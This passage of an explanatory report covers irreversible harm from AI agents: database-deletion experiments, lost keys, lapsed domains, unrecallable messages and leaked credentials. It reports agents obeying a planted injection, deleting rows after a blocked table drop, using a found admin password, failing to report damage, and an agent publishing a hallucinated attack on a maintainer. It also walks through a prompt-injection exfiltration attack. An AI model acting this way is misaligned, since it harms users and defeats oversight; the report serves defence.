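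The table counts permanent losses for the four main models, out of 432 trials per cell. The default account is the one a new user gets by following the vendor's quickstart guide, often with full administrator rights. The restricted account follows the vendor's advice on giving an application only the permissions it needs, except on Kafka, where the researchers had to design the account. "Original rows" excludes trials that destroyed only the backup of the orders.

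| Engine | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, restricted account | Original rows, default account | Original rows, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 of 431 | 16 | 17 of 431 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
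| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | No user accounts | 27 | No user accounts |

Agents using the default account also destroyed protected rows on Cassandra, in 62 trials. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots restored all the rows. ClickHouse had the most initial losses, 68, and recovery reversed about three quarters of them. By default, ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, but it has no such protection for emptied tables.

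The researchers added this recovery test after seeing their first results. They repeated the agents' commands and tried to recover the data seconds later. On ClickHouse, an owner who noticed a dropped table after ten minutes would have been too late to recover it, so real losses could be higher than in the test.

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss on the default accounts, the agent destroyed only the backup of the orders. In 154 of these, it was following the instruction to remove everything not on the list, and in the other 61 it deleted the backup to free up space. The shop lost no original records, but it no longer had that copy if a later mistake damaged the orders themselves. Kaya and colleagues counted losses of original rows separately after the fact, which lowers MySQL's rate from 15% to 7% and leaves Valkey with the highest rate, 11%.

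Some of the remaining differences come from the test setup. Valkey numbers its databases, and every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear staging didn't switch databases and emptied production instead. In another 15, the agent used a command that empties every database, which would have done the same damage in any layout. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the shop's data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. On a real server with a complete log, more of the MySQL data might have been recoverable.

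The researchers tested small open-weight models running on a laptop, and no frontier models or commercial agents. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks. Failing at those tasks did not always keep the data safe, because a model can empty a whole database with one short command, without knowing what is in it. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine, with loss rates on the default accounts ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the agents that companies use today would lose data. The findings about recovery mechanisms are more likely to apply to those agents, since Cassandra's snapshot doesn't depend on who gave the command.

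### What restricted accounts prevented

Most restricted accounts could not drop or empty whole tables but could still delete individual rows, as many applications need to. On PostgreSQL, this restriction cut the number of trials with permanent loss from 59 to 22, almost entirely by protecting the backup. Original rows were lost in 21 trials with each account.

Many of those losses came from a support note that the researchers had planted in the data. It contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders, and agents that had only been asked to summarise recent notes followed it. The restricted account had permission to delete orders row by row. In the task about the full disk, the engine sometimes blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on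 MySQL.

Restricting permissions worked much better where the restriction covered the operation that caused the damage. On Valkey, it blocked the commands that empty databases, and the number of trials that lost original rows fell from 48 to zero. On Kafka, where the account could not delete records, the number fell from 14 to zero. On Cassandra, one permission covers both changing rows and emptying tables, so agents could still empty tables, and the snapshot again saved the data. The one permanent loss there came from an update, and Cassandra does not take a snapshot before updates.

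These comparisons rest on few independent cases. Each engine had 12 core tasks. The researchers repeated them with different wordings, models and random seeds, but the repetitions mostly gave similar results. When they compared whole tasks, no engine showed a statistically clear change in original-row losses.

In the scripted trials, the researchers also tried a filter that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns. The filter stopped every mass update and half of the mass deletions, while the restricted accounts allowed the mass updates and stopped a quarter of the mass deletions. But the researchers wrote the filter alongside the list of mistakes, so its results overstate how effective it is. Neither defence stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because the command itself was ordinary.

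A restricted account also fails to protect data if the agent finds an account with more privileges. The researchers had left an administrator's password in a production table. In the task designed to test this, no agent found the password, but agents tried to log in to guessed administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, and the database engines rejected every attempt. In other tasks, agents with a restricted account saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a requested change that their own account could not make. Two of those 24 trials ended in permanent data loss, one because the agent dropped an entire MongoDB database. The PocketOS agent had likewise deleted the volume with a token it found in an unrelated file.

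Recovery windows help only if somebody learns of the damage in time, and the agent's report is an unreliable way to find out. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise operators to compare the database before and after the agent's work.

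## Lost keys, deleted accounts and lapsed domains

People can lose access to things that still exist, for example by deleting an encryption key, closing the account that holds their files, or failing to renew a domain name. Even an intact backup is useless if its owner cannot open it. A lost key usually locks everyone out of the data, while a lapsed domain can be registered by a stranger, who can then start receiving the previous owner's mail.

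### Guessing a lost key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can read it. A 256-bit key consists of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.16 × 10^77. Suppose a billion computers each try a trillion keys per second, which makes 10^21 keys per second in total. On average they find the right key after trying half of them:

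5.8 × 10^76 keys ÷ 10^21 keys per second = 5.8 × 10^55 seconds, or about 1.8 × 10^48 years

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Computers a million times faster would still need about 10^42 years.

Encrypted data can sometimes be recovered after the key is lost, because the encryption method has a flaw or because the software derives the key from a six-digit PIN, which leaves only a million possibilities to try. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July 2025 draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore measures the effort of breaking in by the weaker of the key and the method. If both are strong and no other copy of the key exists, losing the key amounts to losing the data.

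### Erasing data by destroying its key

Organisations also destroy keys on purpose. Before selling or scrapping an encrypted disk, an owner can erase the key and leave the scrambled data in place. This method, called cryptographic erase, typically takes a fraction of a second, while other methods take longer as disks get larger. For cloud customers, who have no access to the provider's disks, it may be the only workable option.

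NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) advises against relying on destroying the encryption key to erase data if sensitive data was on the device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. The owner also has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in backups or held by a third party. The final version, published in September 2025, clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

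An organisation that keeps spare copies of its encryption keys can recover its data if an agent deletes a key by mistake. But when it deletes a key on purpose to erase data, it cannot be sure the data is gone, because a spare copy could still decrypt it.

The main protection against a deleted database is a copy that the credential used to delete it cannot reach. If that copy is encrypted with the same key as the database, deleting the key makes both unreadable, wherever the copy is stored.

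### Waiting periods for deleted keys

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure store keys for their customers, and all three delay permanent deletion. The Azure entries describe the service as of July 2025.

| Service | Default wait | Who sets the length | Can a user end the wait early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30 days | Whoever schedules the deletion, from 7 to 30 days | No |
| Google Cloud | 30 days | Whoever creates the key | No |
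| Azure | 90 days | Whoever creates the key vault, from 7 to 90 days | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

On Azure, a user deletes a key and then purges it, and each step needs its own permission. An agent with both permissions could complete both steps within seconds, because Microsoft leaves purge protection off by default. Recovering a deleted vault restores its keys but not the roles that gave people access to the vault, so an administrator has to recreate those roles.

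As with deleted data, someone has to notice the mistake in time, but AWS cannot tell customers how much data a key protects because it keeps no record of this. AWS blocks all use of the key during the waiting period before deletion, so a program that needs the key will fail, which may alert someone. But many programs use the main key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the data. A program that has already unlocked its second key can keep running without an error until it needs the main key again, which might be after the deletion.

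In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. If AWS deletes the private key, people who have downloaded the public key can keep encrypting messages with it and get no warning that nobody can decrypt them.

Even a saved copy of the key does not always help. AWS lets customers import keys they generated themselves, and a customer who deletes only the imported key material can restore access by importing it again. But if the customer deletes the whole key entry, a new entry with the same material cannot decrypt data encrypted under an ordinary symmetric key, the kind that both encrypts and decrypts. This is because AWS ties each piece of encrypted data to details of the deleted entry.

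Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key before destroying it and watching the logs for failures. If a quarterly process might use the key, the owner should keep it disabled until that process has run successfully, which could take far longer than the default 30-day wait before destruction. Google Cloud says these checks cannot guarantee that nobody needs the key.

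AWS names cost as one reason to delete unused keys, so an agent asked to reduce a cloud bill could reasonably pick a key that has been idle for a year. That key may be the only way to decrypt an archive. AWS recommends disabling a key when its owner is unsure about deleting it, since the owner can re-enable it at any time. An operator could let an agent disable keys and leave deletion to a person.

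### Lost bitcoin

The owner of a bitcoin spends it by signing with a private key. If the owner loses the key, the coins stay visible on the public ledger, but nobody can move them, and no company can issue a replacement key the way a bank resets a password. The bitcoin company River estimates in *What happens to lost bitcoin?* that about 1.57 million bitcoin are lost, or 7.5% of the 21 million that can ever exist, but says nobody can know the exact number.

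Outsiders cannot tell whether a wallet is inactive because its key is lost or because its owner is holding the coins. Fortune (2024) reported that a wallet inactive for nearly 14 years sent $50 million in bitcoin to an exchange in April 2024. The analytics firm Chainalysis had classed coins as lost if they had not moved since 2014, but hundreds of thousands of those coins later moved.

Researchers can be much surer that coins are lost when they are in burn addresses, which can receive coins but have no usable key. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) found 3,197.61 bitcoin in these addresses, worth $295 million in November 2024, with more than 99% of it in three addresses. That is about a five-hundredth of River's estimate, so nearly all of the estimated loss is coins that might still have an owner with a key.

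### UniSuper, May 2024

Closing an account can cut off access to everything in it at once. When a customer closes an AWS account, for example, the account's keys become inaccessible even if nobody scheduled them for deletion. A cloud provider can also remove a customer's systems by mistake, as Google Cloud did to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members.

In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a group of machines reserved for one customer, for UniSuper. They followed the company's procedures but left one field blank. The tool filled in a default term of one year, and when the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that a deletion requested by UniSuper would have triggered an advance notice, but this one did not because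 it came from the expiry date. Staff could have corrected the mistake at any time during that year by changing one setting, but nobody knew about the default.

The two published accounts differ on how much was deleted. In a joint statement with Google Cloud on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had lost its private cloud "subscription" and the duplicates in two geographies. According to Google Cloud's later, more detailed account, the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds, which spanned two zones of a single region. UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google account survived. In both accounts, the same deletion removed both duplicates, so they gave no protection.

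Backups outside the private cloud survived. Google Cloud says some were in its own storage service in the same region, and UniSuper says others were with a different provider. Staff from both companies worked around the clock for days to restore the network settings, security settings, applications and data. Members could not use UniSuper's online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

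Someone else may also be able to claim the name of a deleted account. Microsoft reserves the name of a deleted key vault until the recovery period ends, so nobody else can take it while the owner can still recover the vault. Other services tie names to internet domains, so keeping a name can depend on renewing the domain. The social network Bluesky, for instance, lets people use a domain name as their handle.

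### How a domain expires

A registrar sells domain names to the public, and a registry keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, sets the rules for most endings that do not belong to a country. The registrar has to warn the holder twice before the expiry date, about a month and about a week ahead, under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*. After that, a typical domain goes through these stages:

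| Stage | Days after expiry | What the old holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace period | 0 to 45 | Renew, unless the registrar deletes the domain sooner |
| Redemption grace period | 45 to 75 | Ask the same registrar to restore it |
| Pending delete | 75 to 80 | Wait |
| Release | From about 80 | Try to register it before anyone else does |

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* sets the 30-day redemption period, during which the registry must stop the domain from working and block transfers. The outage may finally alert the owner. The length of the last stage follows from the total of about 80 days given in *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026).

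The owner may have much less time than this. A registrar can delete the domain before the 45 days are up, and if it did so on the first day, the domain would be available to register again after about 36 days. Country endings such as .de have their own rules. Under ICANN's policy, a new domain deleted within the first few days, typically five, should get no redemption period. An agent that registers a name and soon deletes it may therefore be unable to get it back.

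Once someone else has registered a lapsed domain, the old owner may have to buy it back at whatever price the new owner sets. An owner can also lose a domain in a trademark dispute, but Thottungal Valapu and colleagues describe this as rare.

### What the next owner inherits

After a domain changes hands, customers and suppliers may keep writing to the old email addresses. SIDN, the Dutch domain registry, warns in *Used domain names are valuable* that the new owner can receive this mail and may get into the old owner's accounts on other services by requesting password resets. SIDN also cites a count by the security company Infoblox, which found that buyers re-registered tens of thousands of used domains a day in the first half of 2026. Only some of these were later used for phishing or other malicious purposes.

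Machines also keep contacting old domains, and *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (Miramirkhani et al.) gives automatic system updates as an example. A web analytics service shut down in 2014 and its domain later expired, but some online shops still had its code on their pages. Criminals registered the domain and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 shops, according to a 2022 report cited in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025). *Domain-Z* (2016) found that, over six years, 27,758 domains on public blacklists and 238,279 domains contacted by malware were maliciously re-registered after they expired.

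Thottungal Valapu and colleagues measured the risk in Maven Central, a public store of components for Java programs. A developer who controls example.com can publish there under the name com.example, and Maven Central checks only once that the developer controls the domain. Of 31,853 such names, 4,842 (15.2%) depended on a domain that had lapsed or changed hands. In 214 cases, new versions of components appeared after someone had re-registered the domain, and programs that update automatically may have installed them.

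The researchers did not establish who published those versions. The original developer keeps the publishing account after losing the domain, so many of the updates may be harmless. A new owner of the domain has to pass a manual review to take over an existing name. Maven Central's operator said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but the researchers found versions published under such names as recently as 2026. They probably also missed some changes of ownership, because a domain sold without lapsing keeps its registration date.

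A domain's previous owner can also be a threat to the new one. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, which stays valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it. Among newly registered domains, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain's registration. Issuers had revoked only 4.3% of them. About 7,300 stayed in use on a server for a median of 49 days after someone else had registered the domain. Anyone who could divert visitors to such a server could pass it off as the new owner's site.

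Expiry dates limit this problem, and the industry plans to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029. Checking the domain at every use works better still. The Ethereum Name Service, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, offers two kinds of link, neither with an expiry date. It checks the older kind only once, when someone creates the link. Nearly a quarter of these links had outlived the domain's registration, and none had ever been replaced. It checks the newer kind at every use, so those links stop working when the domain's owner removes the record behind them.

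An owner who wants to give up a domain can avoid most of these problems by moving every account to another email address and removing the domain from software that still contacts it before letting it lapse. An agent told to cancel unused subscriptions might turn off renewal for a domain because its website has no visitors, even though the domain still receives password resets for the company's bank account.

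## Sent messages, public posts and disclosed information

A backup can restore a file that an agent deleted by mistake, but it can't help when the agent sends a file to the wrong person. The sender then has to get the extra copy destroyed before anyone reads it. Whether that is possible depends on who runs the system that holds the copy and how soon the sender notices the mistake.

### How an email leaves the sender's control

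Suppose a supplier's agent emails a price list to a customer at another company:

1. The agent's mail program passes the message to the supplier's mail server.
2. That server looks up which server receives mail for the customer's domain and connects to it.
3. It names the sender and the recipient, then transmits the text.
4. The receiving server replies that it has accepted the message.
5. The receiving server puts the message in the customer's mailbox or passes it on to a further server in the same way.

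The sender loses control of an email when the receiving server accepts it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for internet mail, calls this a "formal handoff of responsibility". The receiving server must then either deliver the message or report that it could not. The standard has no command for taking back a message once it has been accepted.

Gmail's "Undo Send" button works because Gmail waits before sending a message. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* describes a "send cancellation period" of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The software company Stands explains that the message stays on Google's server until this period ends. After that, there is no way to recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Brown and Patterson built a similar undo window, but a much longer one. Gmail's window suits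 a person who spots a wrong name right after pressing "Send". An agent's operator may not see the message until hours later, so an operator who wants a real chance to intervene has to hold outgoing mail for longer.

### Recall within and between organisations

Microsoft's Outlook has a recall feature for delivered mail. The older version sent a second message that was supposed to make the recipient's copy of Outlook delete the first. This worked only if the recipient used Outlook for Windows, had it open, and had neither read the message nor moved it out of the inbox. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives the older version's average success rate as about 50% in one place and 40% in another. In the newer version, Microsoft's servers delete the message from the recipient's mailbox directly, even if the recipient has read it. Microsoft reports a success rate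 above 90%, based on its own employees' use.

A successful recall removes the message from the recipient's mailbox, but the recipient may remember what it said. Copies that the recipient forwarded by hand remain, and if the mailbox is under a legal hold, the organisation's lawyers can still find the original.

At first, the newer version of message recall worked only within one organisation, even when another organisation also kept its mail with Microsoft. Microsoft cited "privacy and legal reasons". Its servers could have reached both mailboxes, but the sender had no right to delete anything from someone else's. In August 2026 Microsoft began to offer recall between organisations. According to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), the feature is off by default, and the recipient's administrator has to switch it on and list the organisations whose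 recalls to accept.

Cross-tenant message recall gives some senders, in advance, the authority that exact restoration requires. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026), it should be most useful for retrieving confidential information sent to trusted partners by mistake. It cannot recall mail delivered to Gmail or Proton. An agent that gets an address wrong may also write to a company that doesn't know the sender and had no reason to list it.

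### Deletion in messaging apps

A messaging app can often delete more than an email program because the same company's software runs on both phones. The recipient's app receives a request to delete the message and carries it out. This works only when the recipient's devices are online, as Wire's *Delete a message* notes. Signal's *Delete for everyone* offers only a "best effort".

Time limits for unsending a message range from minutes to days. Apple allows two minutes, and only for messages sent through its own service, because SMS messages can't be unsent. WhatsApp announced a limit of "a little over 2 days" in August 2022, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *WhatsApp now allows deleting of messages for up to 2 days*. Which?'s *WhatsApp tips and tricks* also gives two days.

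| Service | Time limit | What remains after a successful deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Up to 30 seconds, before sending | Nothing, because the message never left |
| Apple's Messages | 2 minutes | A note that the sender unsent a message |
| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp | About 2 days | A note that the sender deleted a message |
| Outlook, newer recall | None | Copies forwarded by hand |

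The phone may also have kept copies outside the app. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect's Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* describes a trial involving incoming Signal messages that investigators recovered after the app had been removed from the phone. The iPhone had saved the text when it displayed the notifications. Apple then changed its software to stop saving such copies and to delete the existing ones, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*. heise online's *Deleted and yet not gone* reported in 2026 that Signal itself also stores deleted messages for longer than expected, and advised anyone who wants to be completely safe to keep Signal off desktop computers. The FBI needed the phone and forensic tools to find its copies, so when a message goes to the wrong colleague, the more likely problem is that the colleague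 has already read it.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

A public post has no list of recipients, so its author cannot know whom to ask to delete it. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh described the case in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

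The agent had submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and it had reserved this task for beginners, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It hallucinated some of the details. It then replied to the rejection with a link to the article (Willison, 2026). The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online.

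The agent's operator came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered nor reviewed the article. However, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its reports about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without specific direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that stretch, which fits the first explanation. But the operator could have messaged it at any time, and Shambaugh had only logs of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

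If the operator's account is true, the agent had standing permission to publish, and nobody read its posts before they went out. The operator's one correction, "you should act more professional", came after the article was public. Another agent, Tom, wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

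About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, MJ Rathbun, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Shambaugh spent hours drafting a reply on the day of the article, and later judged that the reply had worked for the time being.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, but an archived copy was still available. The withdrawal also misled some people into thinking that the story about the agent was false. Because people had already read the claims, a record with the errors marked was more useful to Shambaugh than a missing page. Shambaugh therefore asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and state exactly what had been wrong with it, and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that a public record would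 survive.

### Where copies of a post go

Suppose an agent publishes a blog post that names a customer, and the blog's owner deletes it an hour later. By then there may be copies in several places:

- Feed readers, which check websites for new posts, may have saved the text. Anyone who subscribes by email has it in a mailbox.
- Search engines and the networks that speed up websites keep temporary copies, called caches. These normally expire, and the owner can often have them cleared sooner.
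- A web archive may have saved the page, in which case the archive decides whether to remove it.
- Readers may have taken screenshots, which the owner has no way to count.
- A program collecting text to train AI models may have copied the page. Removing it from the dataset later does not remove it from copies that others have downloaded, or change a model that has already learned from it.

Any of these copies could outlast the original. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible at their original addresses ten years later. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, a public archive that AI developers also use for training data, so a page could disappear from its own site while a copy remained in the archive.

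Deletion is worth trying, preferably as soon as possible. If the owner of a little-read blog deletes a post within minutes, there may be no copy left that anyone will ever open. If a post has started an argument, someone has probably saved a copy, and these are usually the posts that owners most want gone. The owner cannot confirm in either case that no copies remain.

### What a correction can do

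Even if every copy of a message disappeared, people would still know what they had read. A competitor who has read a supplier's emailed price list can undercut those prices even after the email is deleted. The supplier can ask the competitor not to use the information, or sometimes get a court to forbid it, but the competitor will still know the prices.

The harm from a disclosure depends on how long the information stays useful. A product's launch date is harmless after the launch, but a patient's diagnosis can stay sensitive for life. A leaked password is easier to deal with because its owner can change it. The recipient can matter as much as the content, since a lawyer's advice may lose its legal protection if it is shown to outsiders.

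Deleting a false message does not correct the beliefs of people who have already read it. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that this was not a drill. Staff cancelled the alert about five minutes later, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not inform the people who had already received it. They needed a second message saying that there was no missile, which reached their phones 38 minutes after the first. By then many people had taken shelter or called their families to say goodbye.

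A correction is a form of compensation, and it has to reach everyone who believed the first message, including people who heard the news from a neighbour and are not on any recipient list. The Hawaiian agency had no correction prepared and had to write one during the emergency. An operator whose agent sends mail to thousands of customers can at least record who received each message and decide in advance who may send a correction.

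### The European right to erasure

People whose personal data an agent has published may have a legal right to have it deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to erase a person's data on request in certain cases, for example when they no longer need the data or never had a lawful reason to use it. Organisations normally have one month to respond. An organisation that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it that the person wants links and copies erased, but it does not have to find every copy. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

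The right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for data needed in legal claims, so a newspaper can often keep an accurate report. The GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, such as keeping a screenshot on one's own phone. Many organisations outside the EU are outside its scope, and others are hard to force to comply. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide, so people searching from outside the EU may still find a page that no longer appears in results within it.

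The right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR belongs to the person the data describes. A company whose agent has emailed its price list to a competitor cannot use Article 17 to get it back, because a price list is not personal data. If the agent has emailed customers' records instead, the company usually has to report the breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

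### How reading can disclose

An agent can disclose information without writing to anyone. To load a web page, it sends the server a request containing the page's address, and an address can include almost any text. The server can record every address requested. An attacker can use this in four steps:

1. The agent reads a confidential file, such as a customer's account details, as part of its task.
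2. It opens a web page on which the attacker has hidden instructions for AI agents. This technique is called prompt injection.
3. Following the instructions, the agent requests a second page, with the customer's account number added to the end of the address.
4. The attacker reads the number in the second server's log.

The second page can be blank, because the agent's request for it is enough to put the account number in the attacker's log, and the company cannot delete that entry. The agent has only used a tool for reading web pages. A label such as "read-only" correctly indicates that the tool does not edit pages, but the tool can still send information outside the company.

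An agent can also disclose information without an attacker being involved. An agent preparing a confidential takeover bid may search for the target company's name together with the word "acquisition", which reveals the plan to the search provider. If it keeps loading the target's financial reports from the bidder's network, the target may notice the visits in its logs.

Waghmare and Sufi, whose scale puts deliberate disclosure to outsiders in its highest class, tested whether a check on tool calls could catch such leaks. They replayed recorded runs of agents on simulated tasks, some of which contained prompt injections. In 29 runs where an attack succeeded, they could identify the tool call that carried it out. A rule requiring approval for writes but not reads would have stopped 18 of those calls for review. A second rule also required approval whenever the agent had read data and then tried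 to contact a site not on an approved list. It would have stopped all 29, catching the additional 11 only because it treated a web request as a possible disclosure.

The second rule added few interruptions. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the approved list was empty. Replaying the recordings could not show what an agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a person would have recognised the leak in the web address and refused.

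## Leaked credentials

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that a person or program may use the system. People mostly use passwords, while programs tend to use access keys or tokens. An access key is a long string that works until someone cancels it. A token is issued by a service for a particular purpose and often expires. An agent that works through several online services may hold a credential for each.

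The owner of a leaked access key can revoke it, which makes it useless to a thief, whereas a competitor can go on using a leaked price list. But a thief can act quickly, and revoking the key doesn't undo anything the thief has already done with it.

### From the commit to the first use

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program that stores invoices on AWS. A test fails because the program has no access key, so the agent copies the key into a settings file, and the test passes. The agent then commits the change and pushes (uploads) it to the project's public GitHub repository, which stores the project's files and their history.

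GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories. Dylan Ayrey, who created the secret-scanning program TruffleHog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that criminals monitor the feed, as security companies do. The criminals' software can easily spot an AWS key because its first part usually begins with the letters AKIA. One harmless request to AWS then shows whether the key works.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put working AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each repository public for one of five durations, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight minutes. Nobody outside Codatus used a key from the 60-second group. Outsiders used the keys 139 times in all, including 38 times after Codatus had made the repository private again.

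Of the 139 recorded uses, 126 came from a single operation that tested whether a key still worked, and eight came from a TruffleHog scan. In the other five, one machine tried to list the account's servers and databases. At least 33 of the 75 keys had no outside use. Codatus was preparing to sell a service that warns about repositories becoming public. It recorded only when someone used a key, so scanners may have copied some keys earlier. But *Analyzing time-to-exploit of exposed credentials in public code repositories*, a student thesis by Giltvedt-Winness, Johnsen and colleagues, found a similar delay. Attackers who discovered planted credentials by scanning used them after six to seven minutes on average. An operator who reads the agent's report an hour later therefore cannot assume that nobody has seen the key.

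### Why deleting the key is not enough

The obvious response is to delete the key from the file and commit again. But Git keeps earlier versions, so anyone can open the previous commit and read the key there. A more thorough owner can rewrite the project's history without the key and force-push it, replacing the history on GitHub. Even then, according to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commit may survive in several places:

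- clones, which are copies of the repository on other people's computers
- forks, which are copies under other GitHub accounts
- cached views, which are pages on GitHub that anyone with the commit's identifier can open
- pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change, if they refer to the commit.

Forks are a particular problem because GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together. A commit deleted from one repository stays visible throughout the fork network, as GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains. Administrators can remove the cached views and pull requests, but they can't purge the commit while a fork still refers to it. A colleague with an old clone can also put the key back by accident by fetching the new history and pushing again. Anyone who compares an old clone with the rewritten history can see what the owner removed.

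Force-pushing discards any changes that others pushed during the cleanup, so an agent that tries to hide its mistake this way could destroy a colleague's work and still leave the key usable. GitHub advises owners to revoke the key first, after which they may not need to rewrite the history.

### Revoking, replacing and checking

Disabling a key can take seconds. Replacing it takes longer, because every program that uses the old key needs the new one. Without a leak, the owner would do this in four steps:

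1. Create a second key while the first still works.
2. Install the second key in every program that needs it.
3. Disable the first key and watch for failures.
4. Delete the first key.

After a leak, this order lets a thief use the old key throughout the first two steps. Disabling the key immediately keeps the thief out but also stops the owner's programs that still use it, perhaps including the one that takes customers' payments. The owner may not know which programs those are. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports that teams leave leaked secrets in place because of the risk of such outages. Disabling the key is usually safer, because the owner can reverse it.

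AWS tries to avoid the choice by attaching a quarantine policy to keys it learns have leaked. The policy restricts what the key can do without shutting down the customer's systems. In the Codatus experiment, AWS applied the quarantine 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the cloud economist Corey Quinn concluded from reading the policy that a quarantined key can still run commands on servers and delete the account's audit trail. Quinn did not demonstrate an attack.

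The owner then has to find out what happened while the key was exposed. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria et al., 2026) describes a developer whose exposed GitHub credentials gave control of the firmware for a radio transmitter used in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the credentials could only read public code, then checked and found that they gave full access. The developer revoked them and found no sign of tampering in the commit history, which records changes to the code but not who has read it.

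With agents, even a complete log can be hard to interpret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to prove their identity, points out that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its user. If both use the same key, a strange entry in the log could come from the agent, the user or a thief.

A leak at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how long the process can take, even for specialists. In November 2025 a contractor created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" and stored passwords and cloud keys in it. The contractor had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks uploads of recognisable secrets. The repository went offline in May 2026, but its AWS keys worked for another 48 hours, according to KrebsOnSecurity. On 20 May Ayrey found that another exposed key still gave access to all the code in one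 of CISA's GitHub organisations. More than a week after the first warning, CISA was still replacing credentials. It said there was no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

### How many leaked keys still work

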